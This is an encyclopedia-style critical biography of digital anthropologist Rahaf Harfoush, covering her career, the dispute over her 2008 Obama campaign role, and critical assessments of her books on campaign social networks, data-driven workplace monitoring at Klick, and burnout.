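# Rahaf Harfoush: career, books and work on AI policy

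## Education, jobs and appointments

Rahaf Harfoush is a Syrian-born Canadian author, lecturer and consultant who works from Paris and describes herself as a digital anthropologist. Her work is about how digital technology changes the way people behave, work and think. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General named her to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 people whose job was to advise on the international governance of AI, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use it. She has also sat on France's National Digital Council, which advises the French government on digital policy. She volunteered on Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. She has written three books on technology and work, and has a consulting and public speaking business.

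Most accounts of her career are short biographies published online by conferences and speaker agencies, with much the same wording. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Rahaf Harfoush* and the speaker agency Grupo BCC's *Rahaf Harfoush* share several paragraphs almost word for word, so both probably come from a text supplied by Harfoush or her office. Agreement between such biographies is therefore weak corroboration. The most useful outline is the dated CV in *Rahaf Harfoush*, a speaker profile published by European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in the Austrian Alps. It too is presumably based on what she told the organisers, but it gives years and job titles that a reader can compare with other records.

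### Business school and market research

Harfoush studied at the Ivey Business School, part of Western University in London, Ontario. European Forum Alpbach dates her bachelor's degree in business administration and management to 2004–2006, and the school's *Rahaf Harfoush, HBA '06* confirms the year. The span is short because students normally enter the HBA (Honours Business Administration) after two years of university. In 2006 she also studied media and communications on exchange at HEC Paris, a business school.

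Harfoush's next listed job was at the New Paradigm Learning Corporation, the company of Don Tapscott, a Canadian writer on business and technology. European Forum Alpbach lists her as a research analyst and media strategist there but gives no dates. The agency profile *Rahaf Harfoush*, from Champions Speakers, dates the job to 2006 and gives her title as marketing and client services associate. Her own earlier account supports the research role. In April 2009 she told the Portland technology blog Silicon Florist, in *Chatting with InnoTech keynote Rahaf Harfoush about Obama's use of social media*, that she had been on the research and writing team for Tapscott's *Grown Up Digital* (2008), a book about the generation that grew up with the internet. She worked on the material about technology, young people and politics, which brought her into contact with the Obama campaign.

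She worked at Hotspex, a market research firm in Toronto, from 2006 to 2008, first as an analyst and then as a project manager, a change Champions Speakers dates to 2007. Tapscott's team must have been preparing the book during part of this time, but it is unclear from the published dates whether she did the research as an employee of New Paradigm or alongside her Hotspex job. Her CV lists only "independent consultant" for 2008–2009, which includes the campaign.

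Champions Speakers also lists a job at Nestlé that is missing from the Alpbach CV. Its timeline places the job in 2003, but its running text places it after she finished her degree, which would mean 2006 or later.

### The World Economic Forum

By April 2009 Harfoush was working for the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation best known for its yearly meeting in Davos. European Forum Alpbach lists only one post for her there, associate director of Technology Pioneers, from 2009 to 2011. But in April 2009 Silicon Florist introduced her as associate director of the Global Cooperation Initiative. That description is better evidence of her job at the time than a CV written years later, and people often list two posts with one employer under the better-known one. She most likely joined the Forum to work on the Global Cooperation Initiative in early 2009 or shortly before, moved to Technology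 Pioneers at the same rank, and left in 2011. The date of the move is unknown.

The 2009 interview includes one example of her work in the earlier post. When colleagues at the Forum wanted to identify leading thinkers in particular industries, Harfoush asked her Twitter followers and, by her account, had more than fifteen recommended names within minutes.

The World Economic Forum's Technology Pioneers scheme selects young companies whose inventions the Forum expects to matter and brings them into its meetings and network. The *List of Technology Pioneers 2010* includes two companies in its biotechnology and health group, Aura Biosciences and Corventis. Aura Biosciences planned to deliver cancer drugs inside hollow protein particles, which would keep the drugs stable on their way to the tumour. Corventis made a wireless heart monitor about the size of a sticking plaster.

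An outside committee helped select the companies. A World Economic Forum membership list archived in 2014, after Harfoush's time there, includes venture capitalists such as Ann Winblad and Bill Tai, as well as Padmasree Warrior, then chief technology and strategy officer of the network equipment maker Cisco. If the scheme worked the same way in 2010, the staff would have found and screened candidates but not made the final choice, which fits the descriptions of Harfoush's job. The Oxford Internet Institute says she helped identify disruptive start-ups, and Champions Speakers says her task was "identifying and integrating" technology companies from around the world. "Integrating" presumably means bringing the chosen firms into the Forum's activities. No biography credits her with finding any particular company.

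### Red Thread

In 2012 Harfoush founded Red Thread Inc. in Paris. It later became the Red Thread Institute of Digital Culture, with her as executive director, but descriptions of its work barely changed. CrossKnowledge's *Rahaf Harfoush*, which dates from between her second and third books, describes "a boutique consultancy and think tank" that helps organisations turn digital trends into strategic opportunities. Grupo BCC describes the later Institute in nearly the same terms. YPO's *Rahaf Harfoush*, a biography from a membership network for chief executives, calls it a "think tank and special projects agency". Ivey Business School says it advises on innovation, managing talented staff and foresight, which means working out which changes an organisation should prepare for.

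Grupo BCC gives the longest list of Harfoush's clients, including UNESCO, the OECD, Google, Facebook, IBM, Airbus, Bank of America, L'Oréal, Estée Lauder, Lenovo, Logitech, PwC and Ernst & Young. Most of these names also appear in the Women's Forum's *Rahaf Harfoush*, from a 2021 event. Ivey Business School adds a few more, including Starwood Capital Group, ING Direct and CrossKnowledge.

None of these lists gives dates or describes the jobs, and "client" could mean anything from a year of consulting to a single talk. There is some evidence that her work for Facebook and PwC was speaking, since Champions Speakers prints thanks for her talks from a head of media partnerships at Facebook and a partner at PwC. CrossKnowledge, an online training company, itself lists her on its faculty, which confirms a working relationship. The most specific entry is for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education,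 science and culture, where Harfoush was a senior consultant on AI and gender inequality, according to YPO. This is the client work closest to AI policy, though the description comes from her biography and not from UNESCO.

Speaking appears to be a large part of Harfoush's business. The booking agency AAE Speakers, in its profile of her last updated in April 2026, estimates her fee at $50,000 to $100,000 for a live event and $20,000 to $30,000 for a virtual one.

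According to Ivey Business School, Harfoush leads a team of researchers at Red Thread, a think tank, who explore what the first global digital culture means for the way people live. None of the biographies names a member of the team or a report, paper or dataset it has produced, and no publication under Red Thread's name is easy to find elsewhere.

The fullest account of her current research is in *Rahaf Harfoush* by Thinkers50, an organisation that ranks management thinkers. The research has three themes: how people learn, how they lead, and how their bodies react to digital environments. Each corresponds to a keynote that AAE Speakers offers for hire. The talk on learning covers deliberate habits for absorbing and applying knowledge, so that professionals don't passively accept whatever an AI system generates. In the leadership talk, she argues for managers who combine a generalist's breadth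 with a specialist's depth. The third talk covers how notifications, video calls and endless scrolling affect the nervous system. There may well be research behind the talks, but an outsider can examine only the talks themselves, her books from commercial publishers, her articles in magazines such as *Wired* and *Harvard Business Review*, and a 2022 LinkedIn Learning course, "Humane Productivity".

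### Sciences Po, Oxford and awards

Harfoush began teaching at Sciences Po, the Paris university best known for political science, in 2014. European Forum Alpbach lists her as an adjunct professor on an MBA programme in finance and economics. Adjunct professors usually teach part-time and have a main career elsewhere. Her course was "Innovation & Emerging Business Models". Later biographies place it in the university's School of Management and Innovation, and Ivey Business School's version describes the business models as "disruptive" rather than "emerging".

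Harfoush has probably stopped teaching at Sciences Po. SXSW's *Rahaf Harfoush*, a 2025 biography from the technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas, describes her as "formerly" a professor of innovation there, and AAE Speakers used the same wording in 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile still describes the teaching in the present tense, but it omits her UN appointment, which a profile written after October 2023 would be expected to include, so the text is likely older. Champions Speakers also lists the post as current, in a profile with a timeline that runs to 2024. However, that profile gives the wrong year for the UN appointment, and agencies have little reason to remove old posts from a profile. The two most recent biographies deserve more weight, though neither gives an end date and none of the evidence comes from Sciences Po itself.

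The Oxford post is better documented, because the host institution records it. The Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet's effects on society, lists Harfoush as a Visiting Policy Fellow from April 2021, with no end date. It gives her research interests as digital culture, cybersecurity, social media and artificial intelligence. A visiting fellowship is an affiliation, not a faculty job, and the profile lists no papers from it. SXSW in 2025 and AAE Speakers in 2026 both treated the fellowship as current. AAE Speakers also lists an affiliation with the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, but the centre has no comparable entry for her.

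Her biographies list many honours, and the awarding bodies confirm a few. The Women's Forum, which runs conferences on women in business and public life, lists her among its Rising Talents for 2014. Thinkers50 ranked her in 2025. It also lists its 2021 Innovation Award beside her name without saying whether she won, and Champions Speakers says she was shortlisted. *The Decoded Company*, which she wrote with three co-authors, tied with Walter Isaacson's *The Innovators* for the gold medal in business technology at the Axiom Business Book Awards.

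### "Digital anthropologist"

Anthropology is the study of human societies and cultures. Its characteristic method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among a group of people, often a year or more, takes part in their daily life, and writes about what they do and what it means to them. Digital anthropology applies this approach to life with and through digital technology. It is an established specialism with its own degrees and professorships.

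Digital anthropology covers a wide range of subjects. In 2023 the anthropology departments at Goldsmiths, Manchester and UCL brought together people from across Britain who work in the field, which led to the departments' *Directory of Digital Anthropologists* (2024). One doctoral student listed there studies how tabletop games can bring joy to queer players. The student uses autoethnography, in which researchers draw on their own experience as material, and plans to create a game as part of the project. The University of Oxford's *Professor Miriyam Aouragh* describes more political research. Aouragh, a professor of digital anthropology, studied the arrival of the early internet in Palestine, then how grassroots activists in Lebanon and Palestine used social networking sites, and later the Arab uprisings and the reaction against them in Morocco and Syria. Aouragh did part of this work at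 the Oxford Internet Institute and was a fellow there in 2009, twelve years before Harfoush.

Harfoush's subject overlaps with that of academic digital anthropologists. Ivey Business School says she looks for the "hidden behavioral shifts" that follow when digital networks let people exchange ideas and opinions on an unprecedented scale. According to CASE's *Rahaf Harfoush*, a speaker biography from an association for people who work in education fundraising and communications, her research centres on the human effects of AI, algorithms, social networks and big data. Academic digital anthropologists write up fieldwork on particular communities, mainly for other scholars, while Harfoush writes and speaks about large trends, mostly for managers and general readers, and draws on case studies and her own working experience.

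She seems to have taken up the title "digital anthropologist" after her first jobs. Silicon Florist introduced her in 2009 by her post at the Forum and her campaign work, without mentioning anthropology, whereas the title is standard in biographies from the Red Thread years. The Alpbach CV lists the business degree and the exchange in media and communications, but neither the CV nor the other biographies record a degree or other formal training in anthropology. The title requires no licence, and in her case it describes the questions she asks about technology rather than an academic qualification.

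## The 2008 Obama campaign and "Yes We Did"

Harfoush came to the Obama campaign through Chris Hughes, whom she interviewed while researching Tapscott's *Grown Up Digital*. Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, had left the company in 2007 to run online organising for Obama. He was designing My.BarackObama.com, a social network for supporters that campaign staff called MyBO. Harfoush told Silicon Florist that they got on well and she asked whether she could help. In O'Reilly's *Welcome to Obama Land*, an extract from her own book, she describes driving to Chicago with her boyfriend after midnight on a Thursday in June 2008, because Hughes could see her the next morning.

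Harfoush then worked full-time as a volunteer at the Chicago headquarters for about the last three months of the campaign, roughly from August to election day in early November. She was lecturing about the campaign by the end of that month. *Notes from Rahaf Harfoush's talk on the use of social media* (Chua, 2008) summarises a November talk that already contained much of her later book. The book deal began at a party in Chicago, where a friend introduced her to someone from Peachpit Press, a publisher of technology books.

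### The dispute over her role

By early 2009 some of her former colleagues were complaining to reporters. The New Republic reported that Harfoush had been an unpaid volunteer whose regular duties were approving comments and groups on MyBO, work she shared with two to three dozen other people. Its unnamed sources were former members of the new media team, which ran the campaign's website, email, text messages, video and social networks. Huffington Post described her job of monitoring comments on the site as "rather mundane". That article quotes unnamed aides on inflated credit in general, but quotes none of them about Harfoush.

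Both articles come from the weeks after Obama's inauguration. The New Republic article appears to date from February 2009. It responds to a Gawker list published the week before, *How Many Web Gurus Did It Take to Elect Obama?*, which mentions the inauguration and a White House spokesman's comment from "a couple of weeks ago". The Huffington Post article discusses British press coverage from about the same time, so it probably dates from February or March.

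The complaint was about how publicity described Harfoush's role in the campaign. Her Amazon author biography called her a "key member" of the new media team. Bowdoin College, where she gave a talk, billed her as a social media strategist who had helped develop the campaign. She told The New Republic that the texts she had helped write were accurate, but that "somewhere along the way, small words started changing", and that she had been travelling too much to notice.

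There is little disagreement about the facts of the job, though the Bowdoin description was wrong. Harfoush says she was a volunteer, and she makes no claim to have shaped strategy in the MyBO chapter of her book, *Yes We Did* (2009). She describes working twelve-hour days and phoning supporters who had organised events through the site, to offer advice beforehand and ask for feedback afterwards. This is a little more than approving comments, but it's the same kind of work. She also arrived late. By mid-August 2008, MyBO already had about a million registered users and its main tools were in place.

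Harfoush was a member of the campaign's new media team if volunteers are counted. Sarah DiJulio and Andrea Wood of the consultancy M+R interviewed campaign staff in 2009 for two charitable foundations. Their report, *Online Tactics & Success*, puts the team at 81 paid staff, or nearly 170 people with volunteers included. Harfoush was one of the almost ninety volunteers. Her later biography at the Oxford Internet Institute calls her a "member of Barack Obama's digital media team" and does not mention that she was a volunteer. The description is defensible, though most readers would take it to mean a paid job.

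It is still unclear who inflated the earlier wording. Peachpit's page for *Yes We Did* describes Harfoush as a "campaign headquarters volunteer", so either the publisher had it right from the start or someone corrected it. Even after the row, reporters in Australia called her "an Obama adviser" when she first visited, although she says she had been clear about her role. In Women's Agenda's *Three social media lessons*, an interview from the 2016 election season, she drew on this experience to advise businesses to search for their own names often and correct flattering mistakes as well as hostile ones. Marketing's *Rahaf Harfoush on integrating social and society's changing interpretation of creativity*, published after that election, introduced her as a full-time volunteer who worked mainly with the group managing social networks, and also on email, text messages, design, blogging and video.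 No former colleague has publicly confirmed her work beyond social networks.

### What the book argues

*Yes We Did* appeared in 2009 with a foreword by Tapscott. Its central claim is that the campaign's online tools worked because their designers built them to get people to act offline by knocking on doors, phoning voters and holding events. Harfoush told Silicon Florist that Howard Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic nomination had used social networks and small online donations before Obama's did, but that the enthusiasm online never became votes or help on the ground.

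MyBO is her main example. Supporters needed only an email address and a password to join, and didn't have to confirm the address. This made joining quick, but it also let hostile visitors use fake addresses to sign up and post abuse, so the site needed people to monitor comments. Profiles had two questions, about why the user supported Obama and whether they had registered to vote, and no space for favourite films or music. From August 2007, an "action center" gave supporters a new task every two weeks, such as registering voters or canvassing door to door.

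Supporters could also set up a personal fundraising page with a target, a thermometer showing progress and a few words on why the election mattered to them, and send it to friends. People who might ignore a stranger's request for ten dollars would give to help someone they knew. Harfoush reports that 70,000 of these pages raised more than $35 million, or about $500 a page.

Supporters also created more than 35,000 groups and organised more than 200,000 offline events through the site. Some events were phone banks, where volunteers call voters from a list, and others were supporters' own ideas. A man in Fort Collins, Colorado, served omelettes and pancakes on the first Sunday of each month and raised $200 to $500 each time. A supporter in Montana collected 160 stories and recipes into an "Obama Family Cookbook" and raised $2,000. Harfoush advises companies to set a firm purpose but stay flexible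 about how to achieve it.

There is good independent evidence that the campaign thought this way. The political scientist Henry Farrell heard its online staff speak at a Harvard conference in December 2008. In *The Internet and the Obama campaign*, Farrell (2008) reports that the new media director, Joe Rospars, said nothing was online "for online's sake", and that Hughes called the web "just the vehicle" for meetings, phone calls and fundraising. Farrell added that this fitted experimental research on voter turnout, which suggested that online organising was more useful for arranging other kinds of contact than as an end in itself. The designers' intentions are therefore fairly well established, though it is less certain how much their tools achieved.

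### Points and the activity index

The most instructive part of the chapter is about a scoring system that went wrong. In August 2007 MyBO began giving users points for what they did and ranking them against each other. Harfoush prints this table of values:

| Activity | Points |
|---|---|
| Hosting an event | 15 |
| A donation to the user's fundraising page | 15 |
| Knocking on a door, using the online canvassing tool | 10 |
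| Making a call, using the online call tool | 5 |
| Attending an event | 3 |
| Writing a blog post | 3 |
| Joining a group | 3 |

The top-ranked user was a disabled woman in South Carolina who gave her name only as Patty. Tilove (2008), in *MyBO Faithful Find Themselves Pointless*, reported that she had made more than 76,000 calls and written more than 1,300 blog posts since early that year. That is more than forty calls an hour over the eight-hour days she described, so most presumably went unanswered. At the values in the table, her calls were worth 76,000 × 5 = 380,000 points and her posts 1,300 × 3 = 3,900, for a total of about 384,000. This total is approximate because the values are uncertain. Harfoush's own text puts a call at three points, not five, which would cut Patty's score to about 232,000. The launch announcement, which Chambers copied out at the time in *"Affinity Points"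 and the Online Campaigns*, offered 20 points for hosting an event and 15 for a blog post. The campaign may have later cut the reward for blogging after seeing what people did to earn it.

People went for the points that took the least effort. The user in second place, a Pennsylvanian who went by "tu amigo", had joined 1,341 groups. At three points each, that comes to 4,023 points for a few clicks per group. Another user complained to the campaign that she had just over 4,000 points and stood in 580th place, so a person could get near the top 600 out of a million without speaking to a voter. *My.BarackObama.com — 2008 Game of the Year*, a volunteer's account of the system, reports secondhand that some users invented events or clicked through lists of phone numbers without calling anyone. The volunteer had spent a week helping to run a campaign site in South Carolina and earned no points,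 because MyBO had no way to record that work.

In August 2008 Hughes replaced the points with an "activity index", a rating from 1 to 10 that counted only recent work, so it fell when a user stopped working. Other members could see what each person had done, by type of activity, and groups had ratings too. High ratings unlocked extra resources such as training videos, and local organisers used the ratings to find people who might take on a bigger role. The index also helped newcomers, who had previously joined at the bottom of a long list. "tu amigo" immediately fell from second place to a rating of 1, and Tilove found that he no longer supported Obama.

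Harfoush presents the index as a lesson in rewarding the right behaviour. She mentions the gaming but not the anger that followed, so a company that copied the index from her book would not know to expect it. Patty carried on dialling, but Lisa Holmes, a precinct captain in Texas who had been ranked 359th, told Tilove that the change "really unmotivates you", and others wanted their points back. The campaign had wiped out the standing of some of the site's most committed volunteers without warning.

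The table also supports the book's argument less well than Harfoush suggests. She points out that hosting an event earned five times as many points as joining a group, which shows that the campaign valued offline work. But attending an event, which is also offline, earned the same three points as joining a group. Harfoush later argued that tools carry their designers' values, but the points in this table didn't quite match what its designers valued.

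### The surveillance vote

MyBO's users could also organise against the candidate. In June 2008 Obama said he would support a bill amending the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes. The bill would give the president more power to monitor private communications and protect telephone companies accused of helping with illegal surveillance. Obama had earlier opposed it. He promised to try to remove the companies' protection, but eventually backed the bill with it included.

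Supporters objected through a group on his own site, "Senator Obama, Please Vote NO on Telecom Immunity—Get FISA Right", which reached 23,211 members. Harfoush calls it one of the largest groups on MyBO, though she lists three larger ones, including Students for Barack Obama with 36,719.

On 3 July Rospars posted a reply from Obama on the campaign blog. Obama explained his position, said he was "happy to take my lumps", and promised a review of surveillance programmes if he won. Three policy advisers then answered questions in the comments. The campaign had announced a half-hour session, but they stayed for ninety minutes and dealt with more than 600 comments. Obama still voted for the bill, as Global Comment noted afterwards.

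Harfoush sees the episode as evidence that the campaign listened. The campaign did answer its critics in public, in detail and within days, which is unusual, but the group wanted a vote and didn't get one. She also reports, without comment, that members of the protest group made 215,090 calls and raised almost $727,000. They made about nine calls each, compared with three for Florida Women for Obama and eleven for the students. The totals probably cover everything the members did on MyBO, including work done before they joined the protest. Even so, these were active supporters, and letting them complain on the campaign's own site was probably safer than shutting them out, regardless of the effect on the bill.

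### Checking the book against other accounts

Some of the book's figures are higher than those in other sources. Harfoush writes that over three million people created MyBO accounts. Jose Antonio Vargas of the *Washington Post* reported two million profiles in November 2008, in an article that Boscov-Ellen quotes at length in *More Amazing Numbers from Obama's Online Operations*, and DiJulio and Wood give the same figure. *Barack Obama on social media*, an archived Wikipedia article, cites Hughes for "over two million accounts", which counts against the obvious explanation that some people opened accounts without filling in a profile. Harfoush also used the two million figure in her November talk, according to Chua's notes. The book's fundraising total is higher too, at $35 million against $30 million in the *Post*, while its counts of groups and events match.

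She gives no source for the number. She may have had later figures from the campaign or confused the number of accounts with the three million people who donated online. Two million is the safer figure. The $30 million total works out to an average of about $430 per fundraising page.

A larger difficulty is that the book doesn't compare Obama's campaign with any other. Obama had a popular social network and he won, but he also had a great deal of money, 4,000 paid local organisers and an unusual ability to excite people. "The bigger Barack Obama's head was, the better our ads did," his director of internet advertising told DiJulio and Wood. The closest comparison is with his opponent, John McCain. In September 2008 the Pew Research Center (2008) found that Obama's network had more than five times as many registered users as McCain's, and that both campaigns gave points to their most active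 users. Points alone therefore can't explain the difference.

DiJulio and Wood were much less positive about MyBO. The $30 million was only 6% of the roughly $500 million that Obama raised online, and field staff told them that calls made through the site were a tiny fraction of the total. Jon Carson, the national field director, said that a volunteer in a campaign office contacts 50 to 100 times as many voters as one at home. The site was expensive to build and took a lot of staff time. It was most useful where the campaign had no paid staff yet, because organisers arriving in a new state could find the keenest volunteers already in groups. Overall, email contributed far more to the campaign than MyBO did.

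They also found that the typical MyBO user was not young, although the project began as research on the internet generation. Patty, who had never written a blog post or used Google before joining, was more typical than the students were.

These findings also come from insiders, and field directors have their own reasons to credit field work. But DiJulio and Wood interviewed people from several departments, promised them confidentiality and asked what had failed. Harfoush did none of this for her chapter. Their evidence supports her account of what the tools were for but weakens her claims about how much effect they had. Her description of MyBO as "at the heart" of the new media strategy is too strong.

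Academic work on the campaign came later. *From Networked Nominee to Networked Nation*, by Cogburn and Espinoza-Vasquez, examines how online activity became activism on the ground, as Harfoush's book does. Daniel Kreiss's *Taking Our Country Back* is a better guide to the history, drawing on archives, fieldwork during the 2008 race and interviews with more than fifty political staffers. Kreiss traces the methods to young technical staff on the Dean campaign who went on to found consulting firms, including Blue State Digital, which built MyBO. Harfoush also credits Dean, but she saw only the last few months of work that had taken years. Her book is most valuable for its firsthand account of how the site worked day to day and what its users made of it.

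*Yes We Did* is weaker as a manual for other organisations, which is how Peachpit sold it. Carson thought MyBO's success was probably a "one-off anomaly", and DiJulio and Wood advised non-profits to use Facebook and MySpace instead of building their own networks. Harfoush later moved some way towards this view. After the 2016 election, she told *Marketing* that the 2008 campaign had worked so well partly because Obama was among the first to see what digital tools could do for grassroots organising. By 2012 digital organising was standard practice, and by 2016 it had become much less effective because every campaign was on the same platforms.

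## "The Decoded Company" and "Hustle and Float"

Harfoush's second book, *The Decoded Company* (2014), is also about software that records what people do and uses the record to steer them, but here the people are employees rather than campaign volunteers. She wrote it with three executives at Klick Health, a Toronto agency that handles digital marketing for health companies. Leerom Segal and Aaron Goldstein, who co-founded the agency, were its chief executive and chief operating officer, and Jay Goldman was a managing director. Harfoush was the only author from outside the firm.

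In Notable Life's *Toronto Entrepreneurs' Revolutionary Book Tops Charts* (2014), Segal described how Harfoush joined the book project. Goldman made the introduction, but Harfoush was sceptical because she thought the world did not need another management book. Klick persuaded her to take a few days off from the World Economic Forum to visit. She then agreed to join, on condition that she could talk to everybody and see how the firm really worked. By Segal's account, this was more than two years before publication, which fits Harfoush's departure from the Forum in 2011. It is unclear which parts of the book she wrote.

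### Treating staff like customers

Online shops and streaming services track what each customer does and adapt to it. *The Decoded Company* argues that employers should do the same for their staff, most of whom still work under one set of rules for everybody. Klick's press release on Business Wire, *THE DECODED COMPANY Named a New York Times Bestseller* (2014), lists three principles.

The first is "technology as a coach and trainer". Segal compares ordinary management to an angry referee, who acts only after something has gone wrong, whereas a coach helps beforehand. In *Following the data trail for competitive advantage*, Broughall retells an example from the telephone company Sprint, which was struggling with customer service in 2008. Managers noticed a worrying statistic at one call centre and traced it to new agents who didn't know some features of a recently released device. Sprint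 could then train only those agents.

"Data as a sixth sense" means that people should use both experience and data to make decisions. Segal's example is Project Oxygen, in which Google studied its best managers and summarized what they did in eight principles. He found the principles obvious but not their order, which put regular, constructive feedback near the top and technical skill last.

The third principle, "engineered ecosystems", means using data to build a culture in which staff praise each other's work and help decide what the company does next. Partha Anbil, who reviewed the book for the medical marketing trade magazine MM&M, liked its case for flatter organisations, where rank brings responsibilities rather than privileges. Anbil thought the most valuable parts were the practical tools and experiments at the end of each chapter.

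### How Genome worked

The book's main example is Genome, Klick's internal software. The fullest description is Klick's own account, *How We Harnessed Big Data and Social Technology*, on Management Innovation eXchange. Genome began as a replacement for email. Anyone who needed something done opened a "ticket", which went to one named person and stayed open until the work was finished and the requester had checked it. When the account was written, Klick had almost 400 employees and had created more than 638,000 tickets.

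Once all the work went through one system, Klick found that it had a great deal of data. Genome also recorded:

- which floor people were on, and whether they were in the building, from their security badges
- business trips and holidays
- the time people spent on a task, which they could track to the second
- a weekly rating of each project as green, yellow or red from everyone working on it, with a reason for any yellow or red

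*Genome secret*, an earlier Klick account from Management Innovation eXchange, adds that all employees were logged in from the time they arrived in the morning until they went home, and often afterwards on their phones.

The clearest example of coaching is a project manager running a type of project for the first time. Genome detected this from the manager's record and alerted their boss and team. It paired the manager with a "buddy" with plenty of experience of such projects and supplied a checklist that drew on the firm's past mistakes. If the project required particular training, Genome sent an alert about a short online lesson at the point in the project when the manager needed it. Someone who had run many similar projects would get less of this help.

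The weekly ratings began after a project went badly wrong. Many people on it knew something was amiss, but each knew only part of the problem, and senior staff had relied on the project's leaders to tell them. The ratings let anyone raise the alarm and bring the right people together.

Klick also estimated what it saved by replacing most of its weekly client meetings with an online review. In each of nine teams, 8 to 12 people had met for two or three hours a week. At $140 per person per hour for 50 weeks, that comes to between about $1 million and $2.26 million a year. The new system cost $300,000 to $424,000 in its first year, including about $54,000 to build it. This is a reasonable estimate of staff time, but it leaves out any benefits of the longer meetings.

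Klick's larger claims are harder to accept. The company credits Genome with its rapid growth, but says it had grown by 30% to 50% a year for 16 years. Genome was only about 11 years old, so the firm was growing quickly for several years before the software existed.

Klick also used Genome in performance reviews, which drew on ticket statistics, colleagues' comments, project ratings and "likes". Klick argued that this made reviews fairer, because nobody's review depended on a single manager. The system also gave employees a reason to collect likes and close easy tickets, much as MyBO's users had joined groups for points. Klick doesn't report that anyone did this, but its account is mostly promotional and would be unlikely to include it.

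### The surveillance criticism

Theodore Kinni reviewed *The Decoded Company* shortly after writing about Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, in which a corporation monitors and evaluates everything its employees do. His strategy+business review, *Employee Management in the "Big Data" Era*, calls the book the novel's non-fiction "doppelganger". Kinni saw the appeal of help that arrives before an employee fails, but this help depends on data about when people come and go, how much they get done, and how long they spend on the phone, on email and online. Klick even knew that its staff had drunk 61,392 cups of coffee in 2013, or about 150 each.

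Kinni was most troubled by an example that the authors themselves report. Segal and Goldstein wanted early warning when a client relationship was going wrong, so they tried scanning employees' emails for tone, emotional keywords, formality and how often people wrote to each other. They gave up because the system raised too many false alarms and caused tension among the staff.

The authors respond to the surveillance charge by saying that Genome collects only work data, which the company has every right to see, and no personal information. They accept that a bad manager could use such a system to bully people, but say that a good company wouldn't hire that manager, or would soon fire them. Kinni remarked that the characters in *The Circle* offer the same reasons.

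Neither answer is strong. Work emails are work data, so the first rule would have allowed the email scanning. Klick stopped because the scanning worked badly and staff disliked it, and better software would remove the first reason. The second answer relies on the judgement of the people who run the company, which does little to protect employees elsewhere whose bosses read the book and copy the system. According to the press release, the book includes guidelines for collecting data safely and ethically, but the email project suggests that even its authors found it hard to judge in advance what was acceptable.

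Harfoush herself defended Genome at an event in Toronto in February 2014. In Ivey Business School's *Big Data* (2014), she says that Klick's leaders learned who worked well together and who was good at particular tasks, and that as a result "people didn't feel as micro-managed". This is possible, since managers who can see progress on a screen have less need to interrupt people to ask about it. But she cites no survey or other evidence from staff, and managers can interrupt people less while monitoring them much more closely.

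### The bestseller claim

Klick's press release puts *The Decoded Company* at number 4 on the *New York Times* weekly list of advice, how-to and miscellaneous books, one week after its launch. Notable Life gives the same position, but may have taken it from Klick. There is better evidence for the newspaper's monthly business list, where the book was number 9 in March according to a library blog's copy, EPL's *New York Times Business Best Sellers* (2014). Harfoush can therefore fairly call herself a *New York Times* bestselling author, even if the weekly position is wrong.

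Fourth place is also plausible. The American Booksellers Association's *National Indie Bestsellers* (2014), which covers independent bookshops, ranked the book 32nd in hardcover nonfiction in late February. It was six places below Cameron Diaz's *The Body Book*, which topped an advice list printed by the Star Tribune.

Bayes Business School's *Being an anti-Beyonce* (2021) later applied the claim to the wrong book, calling *Hustle and Float* a *New York Times* bestseller. Nothing else supports this. Most likely, someone took the phrase "New York Times best-selling author" from Harfoush's biography and attached it to her latest book.

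### "Hustle and Float"

*Hustle and Float* came out in February 2019, this time with Harfoush as the only author. The title comes from white-water rafting, in which a crew must sometimes paddle hard and sometimes let the river carry the raft. Too much of either causes trouble. Harfoush applies this to work that depends on ideas, where she thinks people have forgotten how to ease off.

*Hustle and Float* grew out of Harfoush's own burnout, which began while she was promoting *The Decoded Company*. She told the podcast host Bryan Wish that in one week she taught a class in Paris, flew to Lima for twelve hours of workshops and speaking, returned for a day of consulting, flew to a conference in Thailand, and came back to teach again. Her hairdresser noticed she was losing her hair. A doctor said she was exhausted and needed rest, but she kept working until one morning she couldn't think or write.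 For weeks she didn't have the energy to watch television. She and her husband then spent three and a half weeks in a rented house in Brittany, and on about the sixteenth day she had an idea for a story, her first in a long time.

The book grew out of her asking why she and others had ignored the benefits of rest even though they knew about them. On the podcast How to be Awesome at Your Job, she said she had talked to hundreds of professionals, including lawyers, designers and accountants. She said all the high performers among them had burned out at least once, and all told her they had known how to prevent it. This is good evidence that knowing how to prevent burnout is not enough to avoid it, but it doesn't show that overwork made their ideas worse. Showing that would require comparing their work when they were tired and when they were rested.

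Her central claim is that productivity and creativity conflict. She explains it most briefly in a five-minute TED talk, *How burnout makes us less creative*. A factory could judge its workers by counting what they made in a shift. As more jobs came to involve writing, solving problems and planning, companies had no obvious way to measure the results, so they kept the old approach and used time sheets and long hours as signs of effort. But people can't produce new ideas at a constant rate, and they need time away from work to come up with them. A system that rewards looking busy therefore takes away the rest that good work depends on.

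In its description of *Hustle and Float*, Simon & Schuster goes further and says that productivity and creativity "are not compatible". Harfoush's own story doesn't support this. She told both podcasts that her output rose sharply once she rested more and did her hardest work in the evening, when she is most alert. By that account, rest made her more productive as well as more creative. It is more convincing to claim only that measuring hours and constant activity is a poor way to get creative work out of people.

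### Why people overwork

Harfoush blames three forces she calls systems, stories and self, which correspond roughly to history, culture and biology. The history begins with the Puritans, who believed that God decided before people were born whether they would go to heaven. Since nobody could know the decision, people looked for signs, and came to see hard work as evidence of salvation and idleness as a moral failing. The sociologist Max Weber made a similar argument in the early twentieth century, and scholars still dispute how much of modern working life it explains.

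Culture adds the American Dream, the belief that anyone who works hard will succeed. Harfoush points out that this implies anyone who hasn't succeeded didn't work hard enough. Combined with the Puritan view, this makes failure at work look like a character flaw. Magazine articles about billionaires' morning routines reinforce the idea, as did a mug she once saw with the message that its owner had as many hours in the day as Beyoncé. The mug made her feel like a failure until she read that Beyoncé had also suffered from burnout. Harfoush calls the most public kind of overwork "performative suffering" and gives the example of Elon Musk sleeping at the Tesla factory.

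Harfoush's biological argument, that brains need rest and that energy rises and falls, explains why overwork does harm but not why people overwork. In her talks and interviews, she explains that mostly through history and culture.

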